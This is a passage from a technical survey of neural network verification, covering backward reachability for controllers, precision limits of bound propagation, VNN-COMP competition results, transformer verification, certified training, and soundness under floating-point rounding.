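On a set of control problems from the VNN-COMP competition, the slower version reduced the number of pieces from 142 million to 5.3 million. The time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds, because each piece took more work. On another set, the slower version took nearly twice as long as running without clipping. The gain was clearest on the hardest problems. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the slower version finished in 22 hours, while α,β-CROWN without clipping hadn't finished after three days. Each part that a verifier clips away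 is guaranteed to be safe, so a program could store these parts to build up an inner approximation, even though the verifier no longer needs them.

### Controllers that run repeatedly

A network that controls a robot runs again at every time step, and its output affects its next input. Let F(x) be the state one step after x, computed from the network's command and the equations of motion, and let Y now be the set of safe states. By Dijkstra's sequence rule, the states from which the robot will be safe after two steps are wp(F, wp(F, Y)). Longer horizons are handled by repeating the rule.

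The final state alone isn't enough, though. Suppose a robot moves forward 1 meter per step toward an obstacle that occupies the positions from 4.5 to 5 meters. From 3.7 meters it reaches 5.7 after two steps, which is clear of the obstacle, but after one step it is at 4.7, inside it. Every state along the way has to be safe, so the rule becomes

S₀ = Y, Sₖ₊₁ = Y ∩ wp(F, Sₖ)

where Sₖ contains the states from which the system stays safe for k steps. Equivalently, one encloses the states that lead into the obstacle after exactly one step, after exactly two, and so on up to k. One then removes all of these enclosures from the domain, along with the obstacle itself.

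These enclosures cover only trajectories that stay in the domain. If the system could leave the domain and come back, the enclosures might miss a collision, so someone has to either show separately that the system stays inside or treat leaving as unsafe.

Working backward can avoid false alarms that forward analysis raises. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, describe a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, depending on its starting position. A forward method that represents all possible later positions with one convex set has to include the space between the two routes, where the obstacle is. They instead work backward from the obstacle and find that the starting region doesn't overlap the states that lead to a collision.

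### How errors build up over time

Each enclosure is larger than the true set. If one step's enclosure becomes the target for the next step, the next enclosure must also cover all the states that lead to the extra part. The result is still sound, but the errors build up. Boxes make this worse when the true set is long and slanted, because every step adds corners that lie outside the true set.

To reduce this, Rober and colleagues also consider several steps at once, with constraints for every state on the way to the obstacle. They put a box around only the final answer, rather than around the set at every step. This makes the optimization problems larger, so they also describe a hybrid that works one step at a time for a while and then recomputes the set with several steps together.

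INVPROP also treats the steps together. Kotha and colleagues stack t copies of the controller and the equations of motion into a single network, keep the original obstacle as the output set, and reuse the hidden bounds from the calculation for t − 1 steps. Their main test is a *double integrator*, a simple model in which the controller sets the acceleration of an object with a position and a speed. Ten steps give a network with 21 layers. INVPROP took 18 seconds to enclose the states that collide after ten steps, and the enclosure was 1.46 times as large as the true set. An earlier method by Rober and colleagues took 43 seconds, and its enclosure was 4,021 times as large as the true set, even though it divided the problem into parts and INVPROP didn't. If the error grew by the same factor at each step, that factor would be 2.3 for the earlier method and 1.04 for INVPROP.

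Repeated tightening accounts for much of this. At ten steps, it narrowed the intervals in one hidden layer by about two orders of magnitude and shrank the enclosure by about four orders of magnitude.

The coverage of the safe states depends on how much of the domain the colliding states occupy, as well as on the ratio of 1.46. If the colliding states make up 1% of the domain, an enclosure 1.46 times as large wrongly excludes another 0.46% of the domain, leaving 99.5% of the safe states covered. If they make up half of the domain, the same ratio leaves 54% covered.

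A quadrotor model with six state variables gave a similar result. Kotha and colleagues report an enclosure 257 times smaller than the earlier method's, but the volumes they list, 0.0000249 and 0.064, differ by a factor of about 2,570. INVPROP took 214 seconds without dividing the problem, while the earlier method divided it into 15,625 parts and took 662 seconds.

### Refining the domain until one step is enough

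The first bounds for a controller are often loose because knowing where the obstacle is does little to narrow down where the system came from. Rober and colleagues first ignore the network and find every state from which at least one allowed command could reach the obstacle. They then bound the network over this set, which can be much larger than the set of states from which the network's own command leads to the obstacle.

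*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) repeats the second step. It bounds the network over the latest enclosure, computes a smaller one, and uses that for the next round. It also replaces boxes with polytopes whose sides come from the shape of the obstacle. On a double integrator over five steps, DRIP reduced the final error by a factor of 371 in about the same time, 0.3 seconds. It tightens only the set of inputs, whereas INVPROP also applies the output constraint directly to the hidden neurons. Kotha and colleagues left DRIP out of their ten-step comparison because its implementation became numerically unstable.

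Everett and colleagues also obtained a guarantee with no time limit. For a ground robot, they enclosed all the states that enter an obstacle in one step. After 15 rounds, the whole enclosure lay inside the obstacle, so no state outside the obstacle can lead into it in one step. If the robot starts outside the obstacle, it will therefore never hit it, and no enclosures for further steps are needed.

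### Disturbances and goals

Wind or sensor noise can make several next states possible, so the backward set has two versions. One contains the states that *may* reach a target, under at least one disturbance, and the other contains the states that *must* reach it, whatever the disturbance. Avoiding an obstacle requires enclosing every state that may reach it, while guaranteeing arrival at a goal requires an inner approximation of the states that must reach it.

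*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, January 2026), a short paper without experiments, defines only the "must" version and uses it for both purposes. That definition is wrong for avoidance because it leaves out states from which only some disturbances cause a collision. The full paper, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026), defines both versions.

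Its method for obstacles extends DRIP's refinement to systems with nonlinear equations of motion. It encloses each nonlinear function between piecewise-linear bounds, solves integer programs to find the limits of a box, and repeats on the smaller box. Akinwande and colleagues tested it over five steps with controllers of three sizes. Compared with the best earlier method, by Rober and colleagues, the enclosure was about 3.5 times smaller for a moving cart, over 40 times smaller for a simple car, and over 2,900 times smaller for an aircraft attitude model. The new method was slower for the cart but faster for the other two, where the earlier method often ran out of time.

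Goals are harder to handle because the computed region has to be an inner approximation. One could work backward one step at a time, using each inner approximation as the next target. This is sound because any state guaranteed to reach part of the goal region is guaranteed to reach the region. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) does this for linear systems, but the sets shrink at every step, and the method has to divide the problem into parts when a set is empty.

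*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) applies the complement argument to one ball at a time. The method picks a state that reaches the goal, then uses an integer program to find the nearest state that might miss it. Every state closer than that reaches the goal, and the union of many such balls is an inner approximation. In the example network, this would give the safe input (−0.5, 0) a ball of radius 1, twice the radius from the Lipschitz constant. The ball is sound only if the solver proves that no closer state might miss the goal. If the solver finds such a state but stops before proving it is the nearest, the radius may be too large.

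Akinwande and colleagues instead guess a box and check it, as PreBoxes does for a single network. They start from an outer approximation and propose a smaller box in one of three ways:

- SHARP scales the outer box inward.
- CRISP samples states, keeps those that reach the goal, and looks for the largest box inside their convex hull.
- CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains none of the samples that missed.

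A forward analysis then has to prove that every state in the box reaches the goal. CRISP usually gave the largest certified box. *BURNS*, which Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented for the comparison, did better on the cart, with 1.2 to 1.7 times CRISP's volume. It found no region with positive volume for the car or the aircraft, and for the aircraft it had trouble finding states that reach the goal among 50 million samples from the six-dimensional domain. CRISP needed about an hour and a half per aircraft controller. The results give only the volume of each box, so they don't show how much of the true set the box covers.

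### Meeting in the middle

FaBRIC, the strategy in the March paper, works forward from a given starting set for most of the time steps and backward from the goal or obstacle for the rest. For a goal, the set of states reached by the forward part must lie inside the backward inner approximation. Verscht and Kaminski describe the same check for ordinary programs, with the program split in two. For an obstacle, every forward set must avoid the obstacle, and the last one must also avoid all the backward enclosures.

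Akinwande and colleagues analyzed 47 of the car's 50 steps forward and 3 backward. With the largest controller, this reduced the time for checking the obstacle from 49 minutes to 7. One forward-only run can check both the goal and the obstacle, while FaBRIC needs a run for each. Even with two runs, FaBRIC was two to four times faster on the car. On the aircraft, the two runs took about twice as long as forward analysis alone, and on the cart the overhead outweighed any benefit.

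FaBRIC checks containment for one starting set. Its backward sets cover only the last few steps. For the car, they show which states are dangerous three steps before a collision, but not which possible starting states are safe for all 50 steps.

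## Where precision is lost in deep networks

A guaranteed region computed from bounds is usually smaller than the weakest precondition, and in deep networks it can be almost empty. Part of this gap comes from loose bounds, and tighter bounds can remove it. The rest comes from describing a complicated set with too few simple pieces, and can be reduced only by using more pieces.

### Intervals forget how neurons vary together

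Suppose each layer of a network rotates two numbers by 45 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2)

Suppose each layer rotates its two inputs by 45 degrees. If both inputs range over [−1, 1], both outputs range over [−√2, √2]. Each interval is correct on its own, but together they describe a square with twice the area of the true set, which is the original square rotated by 45 degrees. The next layer starts from the larger square, so its intervals are wider by another factor of √2, although a rotation never changes the size of the set. After eight layers the rotations add up to a full turn, so the network returns its input unchanged, yet interval arithmetic gives [−16, 16] for each output instead of [−1, 1].

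Interval arithmetic bounds a sum as if every term could take its worst value at the same time. After the first rotation, the two numbers can't both be √2, but their intervals allow it. The problem gets worse with more neurons, and a random rotation of 100 numbers widens a typical interval about eightfold per layer.

Backward substitution multiplies the matrices together before it uses any interval. For the eight rotations, the product is the identity matrix, so the bound is exact. A *zonotope* avoids the same loss in a forward pass. It represents a set of values as a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1, so a matrix step transforms only the center and the vectors.

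Bounding a ReLU with lines still requires an interval for its input. The faster compromise mentioned earlier, which LeCates and Wu call CROWN-IBP, computes these intervals with interval arithmetic, so more neurons appear unstable and get looser linear bounds.

### Each unstable ReLU adds an error

For a ReLU with input range [l, u], the upper line is too high by up to −ul/(u − l). PREMAP2 uses this distance when choosing a neuron to cut. A lower line with slope u/(u − l) is off by the same amount at both ends of the interval, and any other slope has a larger maximum error. The error is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and 5 for [−10, 10]. It is always less than both u and −l, so a ReLU with range [−0.1, 10] adds less than 0.1.

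The next layer multiplies these errors by its weights and adds them up. Suppose 100 ReLUs each have the input range [−1, 1], and a neuron in the next layer sums their outputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The bounds on its input can be off by up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 in each direction. If the true range is [1, 3], the computed range could be as wide as [−4, 8]. The neuron is always on, but the method has to treat it as unstable because the computed range includes negative values. This adds an error of up to 2.7, which the following layer can amplify.

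Two networks can therefore compute the same function but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter creates test problems by rewriting a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### How the loss compounds with depth

Any number z equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so a network of k layers that each compute this expression has output y equal to its input x. If x ranges over [−1, 1] and the postcondition is y ≥ 0, the weakest precondition is x ≥ 0. Suppose the method even knows the exact interval, [−1, 1], for every hidden value.

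In each layer, the backward pass replaces the first ReLU with its lower line αz and the second with its upper line (1 − z)/2. The best slope for the region is α = 1, which gives

y ≥ 1.5z − 0.5

With one layer, this certifies x ≥ 1/3, or two thirds of the safe inputs. Every further layer loses a third of what was left, so the coverage is (2/3)ᵏ:

| Layers | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 44% |
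| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.7% |

The same lines exactly answer the forward question of how small y can get over the whole box. With α = 0 in every layer, they give the true minimum, −1, at any depth. So a method can bound the worst output exactly and still recover almost none of the safe region.

In this artificial network, one cut at x = 0 makes every ReLU stable and recovers the whole region. The ReLUs of a trained network switch at many different inputs, so one cut makes only some of them stable.

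### Sets that need many pieces

Some precision is lost even with perfect bounds. Suppose the postcondition requires |x| ≥ 0.5, which a network can express as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ≥ 0. On [−1, 1], the safe inputs form two separate intervals. If ten inputs must each satisfy this condition, the safe set consists of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate boxes of equal size. A convex region of safe inputs must fit inside one box, so it covers at most 0.1% of the safe set.

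Splitting the domain solves this problem and tightens the bounds, but it becomes inefficient in large networks. A 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 inputs. If a first-layer neuron gives them equal weight, halving the range of one input narrows that neuron's interval by only 0.016%.

A cut on a neuron's sign removes that neuron's error completely but may barely reduce the error from other neurons. Suppose 10,000 unstable neurons contribute about equally to the error. Cutting every piece in two for 30 rounds produces more than a billion pieces, each of which still has up to 9,970 unstable neurons. Cuts on neurons work well when a few neurons cause most of the error.

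Memory also limits bound propagation. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, standard implementations have to keep the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one accelerator. Bounding 100,000 neurons in terms of another 100,000 takes 10¹⁰ coefficients, or 40 gigabytes in single precision. The paper adapts two techniques from large-model training to split this data across several accelerators. This makes it feasible to verify larger networks but doesn't tighten the bounds.

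### The limit for neurons taken one at a time

With fixed intervals, even the best slopes can only match the bound from the linear program described earlier, which confines each ReLU to the triangle formed by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line. The same limit applies to any method that bounds each neuron's activation using only that neuron's input.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that switching to a dual problem doesn't give a tighter bound. The dual of the linear program has the same optimal value, and so does the standard dual of the original problem, even though that problem contains the exact activation functions. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations, and it limits the precision of CROWN, DeepPoly and the method of Wong and Kolter.

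Salman and colleagues then spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the relaxed problem exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The best possible bound was only slightly better than Wong and Kolter's. The nearest misclassified images found by a gradient-based attack were 1.5 to 5 times as far away as the distance the bound guaranteed. The attack could have missed closer images, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the relaxation also fell well short where the researchers could compute the exact answer.

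Precision can still be improved in several ways despite the theorem. Narrower intervals make the triangles smaller, and the theorem does not cover splitting or relaxing several neurons jointly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier while still treating neurons one at a time. It bounds a ReLU in terms of all of its inputs, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum.

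The example network, y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with the postcondition y ≥ 0, shows the difference. On the square [−1, 1]², x₂ and −x₂ are both at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) are both at most 1 + x₁. Subtracting both from 1 gives y ≥ −1 − 2x₁, which certifies every input with x₁ ≤ −0.5, whereas the triangles certified an area of zero.

| Treatment of the two ReLUs | Lower bound on y | Coverage |
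|---|---|---|
| Separately, using only the weighted sums | −1 − x₁ | 0% |
| Separately, using x₁ and x₂ | −1 − 2x₁ | 36% |
| Together | −x₁ | 73% |
| Split by sign | exact | 100% |

No linear lower bound on y that holds over the whole square can exceed −x₁ anywhere in it. The output y is −1 at both right-hand corners and 1 at both left-hand corners, so it equals −x₁ at all four, and a linear function that doesn't exceed −x₁ at the corners can't exceed it between them. Recovering the last 27% therefore takes at least one cut, however well a method relaxes the ReLUs.

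### Limits for groups of neurons and for intervals

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations, which relax neurons in groups, are incomplete however many resources they use, so they fail to prove true properties of some networks. Rewriting the network as a suitable equivalent one, or dividing the input domain into suitable convex polytopes, makes them complete. The paper also proves that they have a clear advantage over single-neuron relaxations in both settings. Because verification is NP-hard, neither remedy can run in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP.

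For interval arithmetic, the known limits are stricter. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove two of them:

- For any network that classifies just three points, some true specification about those points is impossible to prove with intervals.
- For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, at least 2 apart, that no network with one hidden layer can classify so that intervals prove every point robust to changes of up to α. The number of points needed grows at most in proportion to 1/α.

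The first result applies to every network, but the unprovable specification depends on the network and may not be one anybody needs. The second is stronger because it rules out every choice of weights, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer. Neither result applies to methods that propagate lines.

Networks can approximate any continuous function (the universal approximation theorem), and Albarghouthi explains that researchers have extended this result to networks that can be verified with intervals. If intervals fail on one network, they therefore succeed on some similar network. This is compatible with the first theorem of Mirman and colleagues, because here one chooses the network to suit the function, whereas in their theorem one takes a given network and chooses a specification that intervals cannot verify. But the construction probably produces a network of exponential size,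 so it gives no practical way to train one.

### What verifiers can solve today

The VNN-COMP competition gives each tool a network, a set of inputs and a postcondition. The tool must prove that every input in the set is safe, or find an unsafe one, within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems and that α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT.

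In 2026, 13 tools competed, and the main track had 24 problem sets with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of them (94%). Second place, with 3,108, went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues list results for each set, including these for α,β-CROWN:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
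|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 |

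The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 15 of the 18 VGG16 problems in under half a minute each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. In some of these problems, only one pixel can change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but all their pixels can change, and α,β-CROWN left 77 problems unsolved. No tool proved any property of the binary traffic-sign networks, whose activations jump between −1 and 1, and all 36 solved problems had unsafe inputs.

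SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searches for unsafe inputs and then tries CROWN bounds with and without optimized slopes, but never splits. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which shows how much splitting and other refinements matter.

The organizers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer problem sets first removed images that basic bound propagation could verify, so the 94% isn't the success rate on ordinary inputs. It also doesn't measure coverage. In 1,182 of the 3,164 problems it solved, α,β-CROWN only had to find one unsafe input, which doesn't establish which of the other inputs are safe. Even a proof establishes only that one chosen box lies inside the weakest precondition. The results of PREMAP2 and BernBRS are better evidence of how much of a region current tools recover.

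### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks of similar size. In *self-attention*, the network compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the others by multiplying pairs of vectors, then turns the resulting scores into weights with softmax. Both vectors depend on the input, so their product isn't linear in the input. If an entry x of one vector ranges over an interval of width w and an entry y of the other ranges over one of width v, a standard linear lower bound on xy can be off by as much as w·v. Doubling both widths quadruples this error, while doubling the width of a ReLU's input interval only doubles its error, so wide intervals lose even more precision in a transformer.

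Much recent work looks for better bounds on these products. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) argues that earlier planar bounds may be too loose for real-world models and constructs tighter ones. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues give the bounds adjustable parameters, much like the slopes α for a ReLU.

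The transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 had only two or three layers, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%. Each pixel could change by 1/255. Excluding a tool called ACT, the best result was α,β-CROWN's 123 solved problems, followed by 111 and 70 for the next two tools. ACT reported proving all 200 properties in about a second each. That result is doubtful. Almost no problems in the set have known unsafe inputs, so the set can't be used to detect a tool that wrongly reports every property as proven. ACT also received penalties on two other sets and solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems.

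The newest results for language models cover parts of the computation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies which token receives the highest attention score in the 2019 model GPT-2 when the model's internal values change slightly. It represents sets with *polynomial zonotopes*, which allow products of the coefficients, so they can describe the multiplication in self-attention more precisely. The multiplication itself adds no error in the small model BERT-tiny, but GPT-2 normalizes its values first, which adds some. These certificates concern one attention step, so they don't guarantee anything about the text GPT-2 produces.

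The paper also uses layer normalization in transformers to stop bounds from growing without limit. Layer normalization shifts and scales a vector of d values so that their mean is 0 and their squares add up to about d. If one value is z, the others must add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(d − 1). So |z| is at most √(d − 1), however loose the earlier bounds were. For the 768 values in the smallest version of GPT-2, the limit is about 28, but a range of [−28, 28] is usually still too wide to prove much.

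*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA, a verifier that uses ordinary zonotopes, to language models. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies sequence models such as Mamba, which read text step by step and update a memory. These models largely update each memory channel separately, so they do little of the mixing that makes intervals grow under rotation. The paper certifies documents with plain intervals, and some certificates hold for a context of any length.

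### Training networks to have tight bounds

If the network hasn't been trained yet, training can make it easier to bound. *Certified training* minimizes an upper bound on the worst loss in a box around each example. This bound is usually computed with interval arithmetic, which takes little computation. A common compromise mixes the bound with the loss at the worst input an attack finds.

The rotation example helps explain why this reduces accuracy. To stop the intervals from growing, each 45-degree rotation would also have to shrink its input by a factor of √2. After ten layers, the intervals would be no wider than at the start, but the differences between inputs would be 32 times smaller. A network can avoid this by mixing its neurons less, but it can then represent fewer functions.

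Ladner and colleagues report results for six convolutional networks trained in this way. "Certified" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that α,β-CROWN proves robust within 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
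| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Convolutional networks with ordinary training classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks trained for certification against changes of 8/255 are more than 30 percentage points less accurate, and the verifier still proves only about a third of the images robust.

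Certified training also doesn't guarantee that verification will be quick. In the first pair of rows, the wide network is more accurate but has a lower certified share. If every timeout had ended in a proof, the wide network's share would have been 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network, so the results don't show which network is more robust. The competition used 60 problems from these six networks, including 36 that had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

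Tight intervals around training images don't ensure high coverage. In Albool and Shoukry's tests, the larger networks with certified training had much lower coverage than those whose layers stretched their inputs evenly.

### Enumerating unsafe regions during training

Clement and colleagues train a second network, called a *certificate*, to describe the safe region of a controller. The certificate V maps each state to a number, and the proposed region is the set of states with V(x) ≤ 0. For the region to be sound, every state in it must be safe, and the controller must keep the system inside it at the next step. Together these conditions imply that a system that starts in the region stays safe forever, so the analysis does not have to work backward through the time steps.

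An earlier method corrected V with individual violations found by following gradients. Such a search can get stuck near one violation and miss others far away. Clement and colleagues instead look for whole regions of violations, in a loop:

1. They sample states and label each by whether it violates one of the two conditions.
2. They train many decision trees on these labels. Each tree divides the state space into boxes, and the method keeps regions that the trees consistently classify as violations.
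3. They draw new states from these regions, discard any that turn out to be fine, and train V on the rest.
4. When several rounds find no more violations, an exact verifier checks the whole domain. It either proves V sound or returns a violation for further training.

The region is not limited to one polytope, since V can bend its boundary wherever one of its ReLUs switches.

They estimated coverage by simulating the controller from 100,000 random states and checking how many of the states that stayed safe for 100 steps were in the region. Averages over three runs were:

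| Task | State variables | Coverage, gradient search | Coverage, region search | Total time, gradient search | Total time, region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
| Model racing car | 4 | none in 150 min | 61.6% | – | 29 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

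The new method was faster on every task, but coverage improved substantially only on the robot arm and the racing car. On the cart and pole, the boxes from the decision trees fit the curved boundary of the unsafe states poorly. On the robot arm, training with the region search produced a verified certificate in about 2,100 rounds, while training with uniform random sampling instead produced none in 5,000.

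The certificates had only two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each, or 64 in one test on the pendulum. The exact verifier must also handle the certificate, controller and equations of motion together over the whole domain. For a large controller, or one that takes images as input, it would run into the same problems as any other verifier.

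## What the guarantee covers when the network is deployed

The bounds in the earlier sections hold for a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its numbers. The tool that certified the network may also contain bugs. Some tools certify only that most of a region is safe, or analyze a simpler network in place of the deployed one.

### Rounding and the order of operations

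Computers usually store a network's values as *floating-point numbers*, which keep a fixed number of binary digits. In single precision (32 bits), 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In double precision (64 bits), both give 1. A neuron adds up many products, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

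An input with an exact margin of 10⁻⁹ belongs to the weakest precondition, but a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ can make its computed margin negative. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses rounding errors to find false guarantees from two verifiers.

Toby Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* tests whether a loose bound leaves enough slack to absorb rounding errors, using a certifier that works in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Murray found false certificates for three image classifiers running in single precision, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. A search around ordinary test images found none at the usual sizes of 0.14 to 0.3.

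The slack is less reassuring if someone can tamper with the weights. Murray altered the MNIST classifier to make its rounding errors about a million times larger while keeping its exact outputs nearly the same. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

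Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a switch in an MNIST classifier that responds to the precision or the order of additions. On one GPU setup, a version of this network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time. They tested eight verifiers on four such networks, and all eight missed the switch in the same two. In one of those two, none of the tested setups triggered the switch, although another order of additions would. Because these networks were built to mislead verifiers, the results matter most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they don't trust.

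### Accounting for rounding

Rounding affects both the verifier's calculations and the network's. *Outward rounding* accounts for rounding in the verifier's calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) does this in GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, and also allows for additions being done in different orders. This doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of operations.

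Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding always encloses the exact result but can miss the result the deployed program computes if that program adds in a different order from the verifier. If the order, precision and rounding rules are fixed, a verifier can follow them and be sound for the deployed program. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard to find.

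Murray accounts for the network's rounding error by calculating the most it could change the margin anywhere in the ball and subtracting that amount from the margin. In single precision, this lowered the share of certified inputs by between 0.2 and 6 percentage points for five of six classifiers. For CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46% to 19%, and using measurements from a double-precision run raised it to 33%. In double precision, the subtraction did not lower the share. In half precision (16 bits), which many deployed networks use to save memory, the method certified no inputs.

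Bound propagation can lose even more, because it adds a rounding allowance at every step and the allowances build up. Murray also tested GPUPoly on the CIFAR-10 classifier with an allowance for only part of the single-precision rounding, and the share of images both certified and correctly classified fell from 41% to 3%.

According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA all assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. PREMAP2 computes its bounds with the CROWN tools, so its regions depend on the same assumption.

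### Wrong verdicts

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with 206 planted errors. Its networks give wrong answers on chosen inputs but are robust almost everywhere else, so a quick search for unsafe inputs usually finds nothing and the verifier has to attempt a proof. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

In the VNN-COMP competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 955 faulty results for Agate (an unfinished tool), 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so they don't show how often a tool reported an unsafe network as safe. For most problems, the organizers don't know the right answer in advance and can reject a supposed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

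Rounding makes even this check difficult. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another refute it, and both count as correct. Since 2026, a tool can lose points over another tool's counterexample only if that counterexample meets the limits with no tolerance when the organizers run the network on a fixed software setup. That run also uses floating-point numbers, so a borderline case could still give a different result on another setup.

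### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also write out its proof for a separate program to check. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that proving a whole verifier correct is usually infeasible, but a proof checker can be small enough to be proved correct.

The example network is y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with the postcondition y ≥ 0. When both ReLUs are on, y = 1 − 2x₁. Suppose a verifier says that every such input with x₁ ≤ 0.4 is safe. An unsafe input would have to satisfy

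1 − 2x₁ < 0 and x₁ ≤ 0.4

Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 1 < 0.8, which is impossible, so the multipliers 1 and 2 are a complete proof for this case. By the *Farkas lemma*, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. A full proof is a tree of cases with a list of multipliers for each case. The checker confirms that the arithmetic is correct and that the cases cover every possibility. A certified region could come with one such proof for each of its polytopes.

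*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a checker of this kind for Marabou's proofs as the first certified checker for neural network verification. Marabou also has a built-in checker, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that it uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect the check too.

In the tests in *PICID* (2025), proving safety took 1.18 to 1.6 times as long on average when the verifier also wrote a checkable proof. These proofs can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that a proof doesn't need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

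A checked proof protects against bugs in the verifier, but its inequalities usually still describe a network that computes with real numbers.

### Certified regions and estimated volumes

Björklund and colleagues describe PREMAP2's guarantees as exact rather than statistical, which is true of the certified region, apart from rounding error. The coverage figures are statistical because PREMAP2 estimates the certified and safe volumes from random inputs.

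If 9,000 of 10,000 randomly drawn safe inputs lie in the certified region, the estimated coverage is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 89.4% to 90.6%. PREMAP2 can report confidence intervals for its volumes. If an estimate is too high, the region covers less of the weakest precondition than reported, but it still contains no unsafe input.

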